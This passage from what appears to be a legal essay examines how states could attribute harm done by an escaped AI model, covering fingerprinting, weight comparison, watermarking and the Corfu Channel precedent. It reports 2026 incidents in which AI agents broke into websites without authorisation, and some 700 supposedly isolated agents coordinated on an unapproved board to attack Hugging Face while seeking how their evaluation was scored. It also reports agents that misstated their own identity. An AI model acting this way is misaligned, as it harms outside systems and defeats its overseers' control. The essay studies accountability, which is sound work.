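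Of the 16,925 names these agents gave, 7,854 were not their own, although nobody had told them to lie. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at some point to be the same retired version of Claude. A model's name in the hospital's logs is therefore poor evidence unless investigators know about such habits. In a smaller experiment, the researchers told six models to give a particular false name. The method based on names fell from 95% accuracy to 8%, while the method based on style still identified the right model 77% of the time.

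The hospital would have to set up such decoys before the attack. The style test would also fail if a company lost control of a model it had never released, because the test assigns each text to the nearest model in its collection and would pick the wrong one. Only the company could supply samples of the unreleased model's text.

### Testing a captured copy

If investigators can query a captured copy, they can compare its answers with those of known models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random fragments of text and counts how often both produce the same next token (a word or part of one). Because unrelated models also agree some of the time, the test measures the suspect's agreement with a set of unrelated "control" models too. It reports a parent only if the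 suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with any control.

They tried this on more than 600 models from the public repository Hugging Face. With 3,000 fragments per model, 90% to 95% of the reported matches were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships. With more fragments, the test found more of the real parents but also began to pick up resemblances between unrelated models. The controls mattered even more. When the researchers used only four, drawn at random from their more varied collection, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct.

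These were small models, with at most four billion parameters, and nobody was trying to disguise them. Nikolić and colleagues warn that heavy fine-tuning (further training on new material) or deliberate masking could remove the resemblance on which the test depends. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares how two models' answers change when the question changes slightly, and on one benchmark this consistently beat earlier methods that also need no training. But *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) explains that tests using only a model's answers tend to perform worse than tests that examine its internals, because answers vary more from one run to the next.

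The evidence is much stronger if investigators can copy the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses the order of the many small computing units in a model's layers. This order is arbitrary, so two models that started from different random numbers would have similar units in the same places only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions.

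The test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairings of 21 models. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after it was derived from its parent. The researchers also trained two models on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and the test correctly classed them as unrelated. Comparing the models' outputs was unreliable. By that measure, some unrelated models were closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was, even though CodeLlama is derived from Llama 2.

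Someone who knows about the test can defeat it by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change what the model does. Zhu and colleagues have a second test that withstands this, and even the retraining of single layers, though it lacks the first test's mathematical guarantee about false matches. Comparing weights therefore comes close to establishing a model's ancestry. Obtaining the weights is harder, because police in State B or C have to seize a copy before it disappears and, if the model was never public, the company in State A has to give access to the original.

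A developer can also mark a model in advance. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes such a "watermark", embedded on purpose, from a "fingerprint", which is a model's own traits. One kind of watermark slightly changes the weights so that the model favours certain words in a pattern. The developer can detect this pattern by comparing the marked model with the unmarked original.

Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, tested a mark of this kind on two openly downloadable models. After they compressed the models or removed 30% of the weights, the detector still recognised 85.6% to 94.8% of the marked texts. After brief fine-tuning, it recognised 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other. It raised no false alarms on 500 unmarked texts per model, but a sample that size cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%.

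Other results also show that fine-tuning can weaken a mark. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), detection fell from 54.3% after 300 steps of fine-tuning to 16.9% after 1,500, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports that training a model to follow instructions can leave a mark strong in general text but weaken it in the model's answers to instructions, which make up much of what an agent writes. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes a mark that stayed fully detectable in the weights after fine-tuning, but the tests used small image-recognition networks, not language models. Finding a mark would give State D good evidence, but failing to find one would tell it little, because ordinary fine-tuning may have removed the mark.

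### How much one match is worth

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) defines the two rates that researchers usually report for tests like these. The true-positive rate is the share of a model's real descendants that the test matches to it. The false-positive rate is the share of other models' descendants that the test wrongly matches to it. A court would instead want to know how likely a particular match is to be right, which depends heavily on how many candidates the investigators tried.

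Suppose a test finds the true parent 95% of the time and wrongly matches 1% of other models. Investigators run it against 500 candidates, one of which is the true parent. On average, the 499 others produce about five false matches (499 × 0.01 = 4.99) and the true parent produces 0.95 of a match. A match alone therefore has about a 16% chance of being right (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 4.99)). This would fail even the "more likely than not" standard, although a witness could truthfully say that the test finds the right parent 95% of the time.

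Independent evidence raises the figure quickly. Before the test, the odds that a given candidate is the parent are 1 to 499. Each new piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the candidate is the parent than if it isn't. A match has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 1 = 95. Suppose investigators also find a large unexplained upload from the matched company's network just before the attack, and that such an upload is 20 times more likely if the model escaped from there.

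| Evidence against one company | Odds | Chance that it is the source |
|---|---|---|
| One match among 500 candidates | 95 to 499 | 16% |
| The match and the upload | 1,900 to 499 | 79% |
| The match and a second, independent test with the same error rates | 9,025 to 499 | 95% |
| Both tests and the upload | 180,500 to 499 | 99.7% |

The table assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If two models give similar answers because they learned from similar text, a second test based on answers may well repeat the first one's mistake. In the worst case it adds nothing, and the figure stays at 16%. An upload record does not share this weakness, so it may be more useful to State D than a second test that is nominally more accurate.

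The example also assumes that the true parent is on the list. If there is an even chance that the parent is an unreleased model that nobody outside its company can test, the 16% falls to about 9%. But if other evidence had already made one company as likely as not to be the source, a single match would raise that chance to 99%. Similarly, when Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance, nearly all the matches were correct. They also warn that false matches increase with the number of candidates unless the testers correct for it. State D's experts should therefore tell the court how many models they tried, including those that did not match.

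### Why the model does not settle which state is answerable

Even a certain match shows only which weights did the damage, just as the serial numbers in *Oil Platforms* did not prove who had laid the mine.

Openly downloadable models are the easiest to identify, because anyone can obtain the original for comparison. For the same reason, identifying one reveals the least about who is answerable. Anyone can copy the model, retrain it and run it in any country, and the developer usually has no record of this and no way to switch the copy off. Zhu and colleagues confirmed, for example, that Miqu, a model that leaked from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released. If Miqu had disabled the hospital, the test would have led investigators to an American developer and a French one, but it would not have shown who ran the copy or whether any government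 had failed in a duty.

With a closed model, far fewer people could have had the weights, so a match narrows the search to one company and those with access to its systems. State D still has to find out how the copy got out. The model may have escaped during a test, an employee may have taken it, or a foreign intelligence service may have stolen it. Each explanation suggests a different failure and possibly a different responsible state. The evidence for telling them apart is mostly in the company's own access and transfer logs.

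"The developer's country" can also be ambiguous. A company may have its headquarters in one state, train the model in a second and lose control of it in a data centre in a third. Because due diligence depends on a state's power over the source of the risk, where the model escaped probably matters more than where the company is registered. Proving where it escaped requires records of where it was running, and comparing weights cannot show this.

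### Three levels of attribution

Evidence about a machine, its operator and a government can support different conclusions about each, so it helps to record separate findings. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (October 2026) set out a three-level scheme in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on notifying legislatures about autonomous cyber weapons. A finding at one level does not entail a finding at another.

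| Level | Question | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Which state's system acted? | Several independent forensic clues that point to the same state | NotPetya, destructive malware of 2017: met for Russia, through reused code and overlapping infrastructure |
| Operational | Who deployed it? | A record showing which unit or commander configured and activated the system | Stuxnet: not met, since no such record has become public |
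| Command | Who commanded it? | Proof that the commander knew, or should have known, what kind of acts it would carry out, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | Volt Typhoon, a campaign in US infrastructure that US authorities attribute to China: not resolvable, since the chain of command is undocumented |

The paper's main proposal is a fourth, non-legal level, under which a government would notify a parliamentary oversight body within 72 hours of authorising such a weapon.

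The scheme would help State D organise its evidence if State A's cyber agency had run the model, but it is poorly suited to a company's accident. The technical level requires a system under the state's "effective control", and a runaway system is outside everyone's control. There may also be no order to deploy it and no commander. The command level comes from the Rome Statute, under which the International Criminal Court tries individuals. State D does not need to prove that much, because a state is responsible for its organs whichever officer gave the order. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) also relies on that rule, and it leaves open the standard of evidence required for attribution.

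A harmful act is harder to attribute to a state if the government acted through a private company. Both papers rely on the International Court of Justice's 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, which required the state to have effective control over the particular operation. Financing, organising and equipping a group, choosing its targets and planning the operation as a whole did not meet that test. A research grant or a government contract would fall well short of it.

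Location alone does not make an attack the state's own either. UN groups of governmental experts cautioned in 2015 and 2021 that signs that a cyber operation started from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough on their own to attribute it to that state. The 2015 group added that states should substantiate their accusations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* extends the caution to government machines, which intruders can take over as easily as private ones, and sometimes more easily. As Malik and colleagues quote it, the fact that an operation originates from such machines is "usually insufficient evidence for attributing the operation to that State".

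State D therefore can't use the 600 copies running in State B to argue that State B attacked the hospital. The caution applies much less to a claim that State B or State C failed to stop the copies. For that claim, the location of the servers is one of the facts State D has to prove, and the hosting companies' records may be enough to prove it.

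## What the incidents of 2026 showed about who holds the evidence

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. It seems to have been the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). Australia learned whose agent it was from an email OpenAI sent twelve weeks after the break-in, so it didn't need any of the model-matching tests.

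The agent's task was harmless. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that it had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model had trouble finding the figure and took steps that nobody had authorised. It was outside its operators' control in that sense. But it was still running in OpenAI's own training and evaluation system, so the company had records of what it did, which makes this case about as easy to trace as any could be.

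### The Australian break-in by date

Much of the chronology comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, sets them out in order in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (2026) is the source for the meetings on 1, 14 and 22 September.

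- **19 June, around 4 to 5 a.m. in Australia (18 June in the United States):** The agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally. It was going back over billions of training and evaluation runs.
- **1 September:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, apparently without mentioning the breach.
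- **10 September, 2.42 a.m.:** OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 p.m.:** Staff found the email in their daily sweep of the inbox.
- **14 September:** Staff began checking whether the reported weakness was real. An OpenAI vice-president met senior officials that day, again apparently without raising it.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirmed the weakness.
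- **22 September:** OpenAI and Australian officials held their first technical exchange.
- **23 September:** The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in New York.

Australia lost some time, since Albanese's office did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email arrived. But OpenAI took eight weeks to find the breach and four more to report it.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), an apology dated 28 September, OpenAI conceded that its models had gone where they were not authorised to go and that it should have handled its response better. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company had waited because it wanted to give a full account. That reason is understandable, but delay puts evidence at risk, because many organisations delete server logs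 after a few months and a victim who doesn't know about a break-in has no reason to save them.

At an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The *Terms of Reference* for the government's review of the incident, issued on 24 September by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), also describe the review as following OpenAI's report.

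### What Australia could check for itself

OpenAI changed its account of whether the model had obtained credentials, such as passwords and keys. In the email of 10 September, the company wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any. The apology, as Gibson reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. The change may be innocent, since the company was still investigating in between. But if Australia had drafted a claim in mid-September based on the email, the claim would have been wrong about what the model took. A developer's admission is useful evidence, but its first version may be inaccurate.

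Australia's own investigators confirmed that the weakness existed, but most of the other findings Albanese announced were negative. On 23 September he said that the evidence so far showed no wider compromise of the Services Australia network and that nobody believed the agent had reached personal information, though the forensic work was continuing. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that in November he said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had obtained no personal details. The confirmed weakness shows that someone could have got in, but Australia's public case about who did rests on OpenAI's word.

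The apology covered three other Australian bodies, and their cases show that the victim may also hold decisive evidence. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents retrieved survey statistics and reporting settings. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the agents should have been able to access, because that depends on the department's access policies. Only Victoria's records can therefore show whether there was any breach there. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained technical logs and settings through a public tool. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public.

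Checking OpenAI's search for similar incidents would be much harder than checking one server. Information Age reported in October that the company was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors and spending more than half a million US dollars a day. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A court-appointed expert could examine the log of one known run, but could hardly repeat that search to see what the company had missed. So if a state never received a notification, that is only weak evidence that it was unaffected.

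PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* is mainly about the government's preparedness, but it also concludes that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate. It acknowledges that developers have "the greatest visibility" of what their models do. On 10 November the government released only the review's 18 recommendations, and Albanese suggested that it withheld the rest for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A claimant in court would face the same security concern, because it would have to show the other side its evidence, including evidence of weaknesses in its own systems.

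### Hugging Face, investigated from inside and outside

OpenAI found the Australian breach when a later breach, at the model repository Hugging Face, led it to review its earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July during a cybersecurity evaluation. This time the victim disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later, Smalley and Greig report. In its August post-mortem, OpenAI called the Hugging Face breach a "warning shot", a phrase that *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* highlights (Chesterman, 2026).

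METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, not stealing the answers.

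Findings like these are hard to make from the victim's side. Hugging Face's logs could show the traffic that arrived, but not the roughly 500 agents that used the board without joining the attack, or the reasoning of those that did join. To learn about either, an investigator needs the agents' transcripts, and therefore the developer's cooperation. A court would want to know who selected the material that METR saw and whether anything was missing from it. If the answers satisfied the court, it could give METR's report the kind of weight that the UN missions' reports had in the Myanmar case.

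The finding on motive is weaker than the count of agents that posted a message or sent an attack. To say why an agent did so, investigators have to interpret what it wrote while working, and models do not always write down what drives their behavior. A claimant alleging a failure of due diligence can mostly do without the motive, but does need evidence of what managers and officials understood about the risk before July. Agent transcripts would not establish that.

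Transluce, an AI safety organisation, investigated OpenAI's agents from outside the company. Its report, published on 23 September, the day Albanese spoke, identified several more attempts by the agents to get into websites. According to Hashim, the activity seems to have begun as early as 6 March, months before the incidents already reported, and continued until at least 16 September. Transluce tentatively concluded that agents might still be getting around restrictions.

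Outside evidence of this kind is limited to traces in places where outsiders can look, so the activity may have begun before 6 March, the earliest date Transluce found. Whose agents left the traces can also be disputed. But OpenAI did not decide what Transluce would find, and that independence makes the evidence valuable. The end date is especially awkward for OpenAI, which on 16 September also published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour that "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". It disclosed several incidents that day but left out the Australian one, which it had known about for at least five weeks.

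In a lawsuit, METR's investigation could explain an incident that everyone already knew about, while Transluce's could show that there were incidents before the known ones. Those earlier incidents would help a claimant argue that someone should have foreseen the danger.

### How the other incidents came out

EJIL: Talk! cites a Reuters report of 4 September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Nobody had publicly disclosed the takeover in the months before that report. Germany is therefore another state on whose territory an American company's agents may have interfered with a computer system. It matters when OpenAI first learned of the takeover, because if it knew before 18 June, the Australian breach repeated a kind of incident it already knew about.

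Anthropic, a rival developer, announced its incidents itself. In July it disclosed that its agents had compromised the systems of at least three organisations, and on 9 September it reported a fourth incident, involving an early version of its model Claude. In the July disclosure it did not name the organisations affected. The victims may have wanted this, but a government reading the announcement could not tell whether any of them was in its country, and a state can't bring a claim over an injury it doesn't know about.

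Google's incident took longer to become public. By Hashim's account, Google's models hacked other companies in May, the company discovered this in July, and the public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal in September.

In both the Google and Australian cases, the developer knew weeks before the public did. The one major exception is Hugging Face, a technology company that noticed the intrusion and announced it before the developer did. Services Australia runs a round-the-clock security centre but did not notice a brief visit to a statistics portal. An ordinary hospital or water company may well do no better, at least if nothing stops working.

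### If Australia sued the United States

To bring a claim over the Australian incident before the International Court of Justice, Australia would need US consent or a treaty that covered the dispute, because the United States no longer accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Even then, Australia would have to argue that the United States failed in its own duty to prevent harm, since nothing in the record suggests that OpenAI was acting for the US government.

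| What Australia must prove | What is already public | Who has the missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model entered the portal | OpenAI admits it | OpenAI, in the log of the run |
| The model was under US jurisdiction | OpenAI is an American company | OpenAI, which knows where the run took place |
| US officials knew of the danger, or should have | OpenAI says it found the breach in August | US agencies, and OpenAI for anything it told them earlier |
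| The United States could have done more | OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the activity | US agencies, on their powers and what they did with them |
| The harm and its cost | Both sides say the agent read and wrote files | Australia |

The evidence in the first row mostly helps Australia, but OpenAI's apology carries less legal weight than an admission by the United States would. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in Congo, the Court said it would pay particular attention to reliable evidence in which a state's representative acknowledges facts unfavourable to that state. OpenAI does not represent the United States. Its apology is still strong evidence, because a company rarely invents an embarrassing break-in, but the United States could dispute the details without contradicting itself.

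Albanese, by contrast, represents Australia. On 10 November he described the direct implications of the incident as "minor", though he added that it was serious and that similar incidents elsewhere might do more damage. American lawyers would rely heavily on the word "minor", because one of the duties that Australia might invoke, the duty to prevent *significant* harm across borders, may not apply to minor harm.

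Australia's claim is weakest on what the US government knew. OpenAI says it did not know in June what its agent had done. If that is true, it could not have told the government. Australia would have to show that the danger was apparent earlier. It could point to the hijacked German website and to the activity that Transluce dates to March, then ask what OpenAI reported to US agencies in the spring and what those agencies asked it. The records that would answer those questions are in the United States. If the agencies asked nothing, the case would depend on whether they should have.

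OpenAI said in September that its current systems "would have detected" the activity and alerted staff for urgent review. It had also cut these research environments off from the live internet. This is good evidence that a developer could have prevented the breach with measures it was able to adopt within a few months, but not that the US government had the power to require those measures in June or that a reasonable government would have done so.

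The long delay in telling Australia would add little to its claim, although it angered the Australian government more than anything else. The agent entered the portal in June and OpenAI discovered the breach in August, so a late warning cannot have caused the entry. The delay left the weakness unrepaired for longer than necessary, which would matter if someone else had used it in the meantime, but Australia has not alleged that.

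To claim compensation, Australia could list the hours that Services Australia spent checking, repairing and hardening the portal, including overnight work by its security analysts. But when the Court assessed in 2018 what Nicaragua owed Costa Rica for damage to a border wetland, it held that a state generally cannot recover its officials' regular salaries, though it may recover extra pay or the cost of extra staff. That rule would probably exclude most of the hours. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government also ordered departments to review outdated computer systems urgently. This could be the largest expense, but much of the money would go to fixing weaknesses that existed before any agent found them. Australia might recover overtime and contractors' fees for one small portal, and perhaps obtain a declaration that the United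 States had broken its duty.

Unsurprisingly, Australia has concentrated on the company. Van Benthem observed on 2 October that the incidents had so far involved relations among companies or between companies and governments, but not relations between states. Australia's public measures since then have also focused on companies, with plans for a safety regulator, reporting duties and possibly a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. There may also be political reasons. Hall, in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*, calls Australia a close ally of the United States and quotes Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, as saying that Australia wants OpenAI to be there.

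Even the domestic case has gone slowly. Albanese promised "legal consequences" in September, and the inquiry he announced would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Bot Mutiny says the Guardian was reporting by November that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over Medicare.

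The most useful evidence may come from a lawsuit brought by someone else. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported that month. An American court can order the company to hand over internal documents, a power the International Court of Justice lacks. If the lawsuit made public any documents about what OpenAI knew in the spring, Australia could use them too.

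### Without a developer that owns up

OpenAI had reasons to tell Australia. It sells its products there, it had already promised after the Hugging Face incident to search for others, and concealment would have looked far worse if discovered later. None of this would persuade a developer in a country hostile to the victim, particularly if its own government wanted it to stay silent. A bankrupt developer might be willing to help but unable to, because it has stopped paying for the servers that held its logs and the engineers who could read them have left.

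There may be no central record to disclose for an openly downloadable model, because each operator has at most a record of its own copy. OpenAI's review took weeks and thousands of processors, but was possible because the company had kept its own agents' records. Nobody could do the same review for a model running on thousands of unrelated computers.

The hypothetical hospital in State D has one advantage over Services Australia, because a network outage would bring in investigators the same day, while the logs are fresh, whereas nobody has a reason to inspect a statistics portal that keeps working. State D would learn that something had happened without a developer's email, but it might well need one to learn which company's system caused the outage and how that system got out. If no email came, its more realistic targets would be the states where it could find the servers.

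## The Corfu Channel case and its inference from control of territory

If State D sues State B or State C for failing to stop copies of the model on its territory, State D will have to prove what that state's government knew. The leading judgment on this problem is *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which the International Court of Justice found that Albania must have known about a minefield off its coast. Nobody could show who had laid the mines, and Britain had no direct evidence that any Albanian had seen them being laid.

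### Two destroyers and three theories

On 22 October 1946, four British warships sailed north through the strait between Corfu and Albania. They followed a channel that the Royal Navy had cleared of mines in 1944 and checked in early 1945. Off the Albanian port of Saranda, the destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine. The *Volage* took it in tow and struck another mine. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured, while the Court's unofficial summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45 dead.

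Three weeks later, British minesweepers entered Albanian waters against Albania's wishes and cut loose 22 moored mines of the German GY type. Albania's lawyers suggested that somebody had laid this minefield after the explosions. The Court thought this too improbable. The damage was consistent with GY mines, so Albania's suggestion required at least two other GY mines to have been lying close together in a cleared channel, in the same place where the new minefield was later found.

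The first of Britain's three theories was that Albania had laid the mines itself. Albania replied that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain never formally dropped the accusation but offered no evidence for it, and the Court spent little time on it.

The second theory was that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's agreement. Britain's main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two minesweepers at the Yugoslav port of Sibenik about four days before the explosions. The Court sent two naval experts to Sibenik. They found that he could have seen the loading from a passing launch, but could not have seen the moored ships from a house he visited that evening.

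The Court did not decide whether Kovacic was truthful, because his story would not have been enough even if it was true. Evidence that ships loaded mines at Sibenik does not prove that the same ships laid them off Saranda, and he knew about the minelaying only from what others had told him. Britain also pointed to Yugoslavia's supposed stock of GY mines and its treaty of friendship with Albania. But Britain had not proved that the stock existed, and a treaty between two states does not show that they committed a crime together. The Court said that so grave a charge required more certainty.

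That left the third theory, that Albania must have known about the minelaying, whoever did it.

### From control of territory to knowledge

The Court's reasoning on the third theory has four steps:

1. The position of the minefield did not prove that Albania knew of it. A state's control over its territory, taken alone, "neither involves prima facie responsibility nor shifts the burden of proof".
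2. Albania still owed an explanation. A state in this position can't simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it may have to say what it did to find out.
3. Because a state has exclusive control within its borders, its victim often cannot get direct proof. The victim should therefore have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".
4. The inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt. They carry special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion.

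The third step, which claimants' lawyers like to quote, only widens the kinds of evidence a claimant can use, and the fourth keeps the required certainty very high. In *Corfu Channel Case*, a comment in the American Journal of International Law, Wright (1949) nevertheless thought that the more generous approach to evidence "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". This view has some merit, because once Britain had assembled its circumstantial case, Albania needed a good explanation, and the Court held the lack of one against it.

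The Court relied on two groups of facts. One was Albania's behaviour before and after the explosions. Albania had watched these waters closely since May 1946, when a shore battery fired towards two British cruisers. It then insisted that foreign ships ask permission before entering. An officer who had temporarily commanded the coastal defences that October testified that look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. Both sides agreed that the mines had been laid recently, which meant they were laid while this watch was in force. The Court therefore thought it rather unlikely that Albania knew nothing about them.

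After the British sweep, Albania sent the United Nations two telegrams protesting about the Royal Navy, but in neither did it object to the mining of its waters. Albania did not warn shipping about the minefield or open an investigation, although Greece had set up an inquiry at once. The Court thought this behaviour would make sense if Albania knew about the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

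The other group of facts concerned what people on shore could see. The minelayers had carefully laid two rows of mines, which would have kept them in the area for two to two and a half hours. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the coast. Albania admitted having look-out posts at Cape Kiephali and St George's Monastery, both of which overlook the strait.

In January 1949 the Court's experts tested the view from the monastery. On a moonless night, a small motor ship with no funnel or lights followed the line of the mines. Observers at the monastery heard its engine at 1,800 metres and first saw it at 670 metres. They lost sight of it behind some trees, but once they found it again they could follow it to about 1,900 metres. The experts considered it "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and look-outs with binoculars kept a normal watch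 at the monastery, Cape Kiephali and Denta Point.

The Court concluded from this evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge. It did not determine who laid it or when, so it assumed the date most favourable to Albania, the night before the explosions. Even on that assumption, Albania had nearly two hours to warn the British ships, because a look-out reported them at about 1 p.m. and the *Saumarez* did not hit the mine until nearly 3 p.m. The Court held Albania responsible because it knew of the danger and did not warn the ships.

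### Krylov's objection and the other dissents

The judges held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov*, the Soviet judge Krylov (1949) doubted that one state could be held responsible to another on indirect evidence, at least of the sort Britain had produced. He argued that a finding of responsibility affects a state's honour and its standing among other states, so it requires clear and indisputable facts, and "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities".

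The majority has a good answer to this in principle. Every legal system admits indirect evidence, and a court that refused it would give an advantage to a state that controls the only place where direct evidence exists. Azevedo (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo*, was not convinced that Albania knew, but he agreed with the majority on this point, noting that national courts have passed even death sentences on indirect evidence.

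Krylov's criticism of the evidence itself is harder to answer. The observers in the night test were expecting the ship and knew when it had left port. They first saw it at 670 metres, but the nearest mine was 2,000 metres from the monastery. Nobody knew the weather on the night of the minelaying, because the date was unknown. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha* (1949) pointed out that it could have been any night between 15 May and 22 October. Judge Zoričić noted in a declaration added to the judgment that a look-out might see ships go by without realising that they were laying mines.

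The experts thought Denta Point an obvious place for a look-out post, but Britain had not proved that there was one in 1946. The majority therefore relied on the other two posts. According to the experts' February report, observers at Cape Kiephali would have seen minelayers working in either direction, and observers at the monastery would also have seen them if they worked from south to north.

But those conclusions assumed that the ships came from the north and returned there. When judges asked further questions, the experts also considered ships that came from the south and went back south. If such ships had laid the mines on their way out, lookouts at Cape Kiephali would not have seen them, those at the monastery might not have, and only those at Denta Point certainly would have. Laying the mines this way would also have been sensible, since the ships would not have had to cross their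 own minefield as they left. The experts' answers are printed in an annex to the judgment, but the majority never addresses this possibility in its reasoning.

Because of that gap in the evidence from the coast, more depends on how Albania behaved. In *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* (1949), Ečer, whom Albania had chosen as a judge for the case, listed facts that the majority had left out. Albania had agreed in principle to a British sweep and had proposed a joint commission to settle which area it should cover. Britain's counsel had conceded that the local authorities might not have known about the minelaying. Ečer also argued that, on the evidence before the Court, Albania first learned of the minefield from a British note of 9 December. The majority believed that Albania already knew of the discovery when it sent its telegrams in November. If Ečer was right, Albania's ignorance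 would explain why the telegrams did not mention the mines.

Badawi warned more generally against reading guilt into a government's behaviour, because it may reflect an internal compromise or advice from an ally, and even an innocent person can look guilty. He also argued that evidence too weak to prove collusion could not prove knowledge. That argument is less persuasive. Collusion would have required knowledge, but Albania could have known about the minelaying without colluding, so knowledge is easier to prove. For example, evidence that somebody on the coast saw the minelayers could support a finding of knowledge regardless of whose ships they were.

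Krylov also objected that, even if Albania had known, its coastguards had neither the time nor the equipment to warn the ships. The majority answered that a warning was "perfectly possible" in two hours, without explaining how the coastguards would have sent it.

Judge Azevedo reached the same result as the majority on a different ground. He would have held Albania responsible for negligence because it had organised its coastal watch without putting a look-out at the best spot. Judges Krylov and Badawi rejected this reasoning, and Badawi denied that states have any general duty to watch their coasts. The majority relied on its finding that Albania actually knew of the minelaying, not on negligence, so *Corfu Channel* is weak authority for holding a state responsible merely because it failed to look.

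On balance, the majority answers Krylov's general objection to indirect evidence but not his objection to the particular evidence in this case. It is easy to believe that Albania very probably knew about the minelaying, but much harder to see how the Court excluded reasonable doubt without knowing the date, the weather or the minelayers' route.

### The seized mines and the compensation

Britain's case depended on mines that it had swept from Albanian waters without permission. It argued that it had to secure them before the minelayers or Albania could remove them, and that doing so would help an international court. The judges unanimously held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty. They thought that a right to intervene to collect evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states and would be easy to abuse.

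Still, the judges relied on the mines as evidence, and Britain's only penalty was a declaration that it had broken the law. State D might similarly hack into a data centre in State B to copy the model's weights before somebody deletes them. On this precedent, the intrusion would probably be unlawful, but the Court might well use the weights anyway. State B would certainly ask whether State D had altered them.

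A second judgment under the same title, *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), set the compensation in December. Albania did not appear, arguing that the Court could decide only whether compensation was owed, not how much. When one party does not appear, the Court must still satisfy itself that the claim is well founded, but the judges said they did not have to check every detail. They had two Dutch naval experts examine the figures for the ships.

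The Court awarded £843,947 by twelve votes to two:

| Loss | Award |
|---|---|
| Replacing the *Saumarez* | £700,087 |
| Damage to the *Volage* | £93,812 |
| Pensions, medical treatment and other costs for the dead and injured | £50,048 |

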